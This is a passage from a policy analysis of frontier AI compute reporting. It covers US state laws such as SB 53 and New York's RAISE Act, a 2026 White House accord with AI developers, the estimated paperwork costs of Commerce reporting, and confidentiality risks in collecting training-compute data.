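American state laws use compute to determine which developers they cover, but otherwise mostly leave it out. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with a model above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They don't have to tell anyone how many operations a model took. A developer whose own count falls just under the compute threshold doesn't file, and the attorney general would need some other reason to suspect that it was covered.

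New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same 10^26 threshold and also relies on safety plans and incident reports. It gives oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and is used to examining company records. That experience could matter more than the act's wording if the office asks how a developer counted its compute. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar state law.

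The most recent federal step is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29, 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent chips to several of those companies, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

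Under the accord, companies are to monitor their models during training and use, give an internal team the power to test those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. None of these four measures includes a report on compute. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Two companies could therefore follow it faithfully, use different auditors, and produce findings that nobody could compare.

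The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, and a common way of counting operations would be easy to agree on, since it wouldn't commit anyone to training less. Until then, the federal government has no regular source for the figure, apart from whatever companies tell it privately. The monthly reports under the remote-access rule cover chip shipments to certain countries and contain nothing on training.

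### What the reports would cost

The paperwork would be cheap. Commerce estimated that its 2024 proposal would take 5,000 hours a year across all the new respondents, and it thought that no more than 15 companies were over the thresholds. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each. Even at $200 an hour, the whole industry would spend $1 million a year, which is less than half a percent of the roughly $259 million that the 60,000-chip run above would cost at $2 per chip-hour. Commerce may have guessed low, as agencies often do, but even ten times as much paperwork would cost less than 4 percent as much as that run.

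The risk to confidentiality is the more serious drawback. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. Under the proposal, one department would have held the leading developers' training plans for the next six months, descriptions of how they protected their weights, and the results of tests for help with biological weapons or hacking. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such answers unless the president finds that withholding them would harm national defense, but that ban doesn't prevent theft. Companies were to email their quarterly notices to Commerce, and Chinese hackers had read the department's mailboxes the year before.

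Foreign customers have a separate reason to worry, because officials who can demand records about AI training may want to use them for other purposes. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts. They fear that such access would make foreign customers less willing to use American clouds. This concern hardly applies to a report that Meta files about itself.

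Officials could lower the risk by asking for less. To compare developers, they need past totals, the types of chip and the counting method. They don't need future plans or a description of a company's defenses, although they may want those for other purposes. Someone who stole last quarter's totals would have more accurate versions of figures that Epoch AI already estimates publicly. Officials could also accept broad ranges, which would be enough to sort companies by size but not to determine whether a model was just over a threshold.

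Heim and colleagues suggest another way to protect confidentiality. Providers would keep the records and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so the government would hold little data that anyone could steal. But officials couldn't compare developers whose records they hadn't seen.
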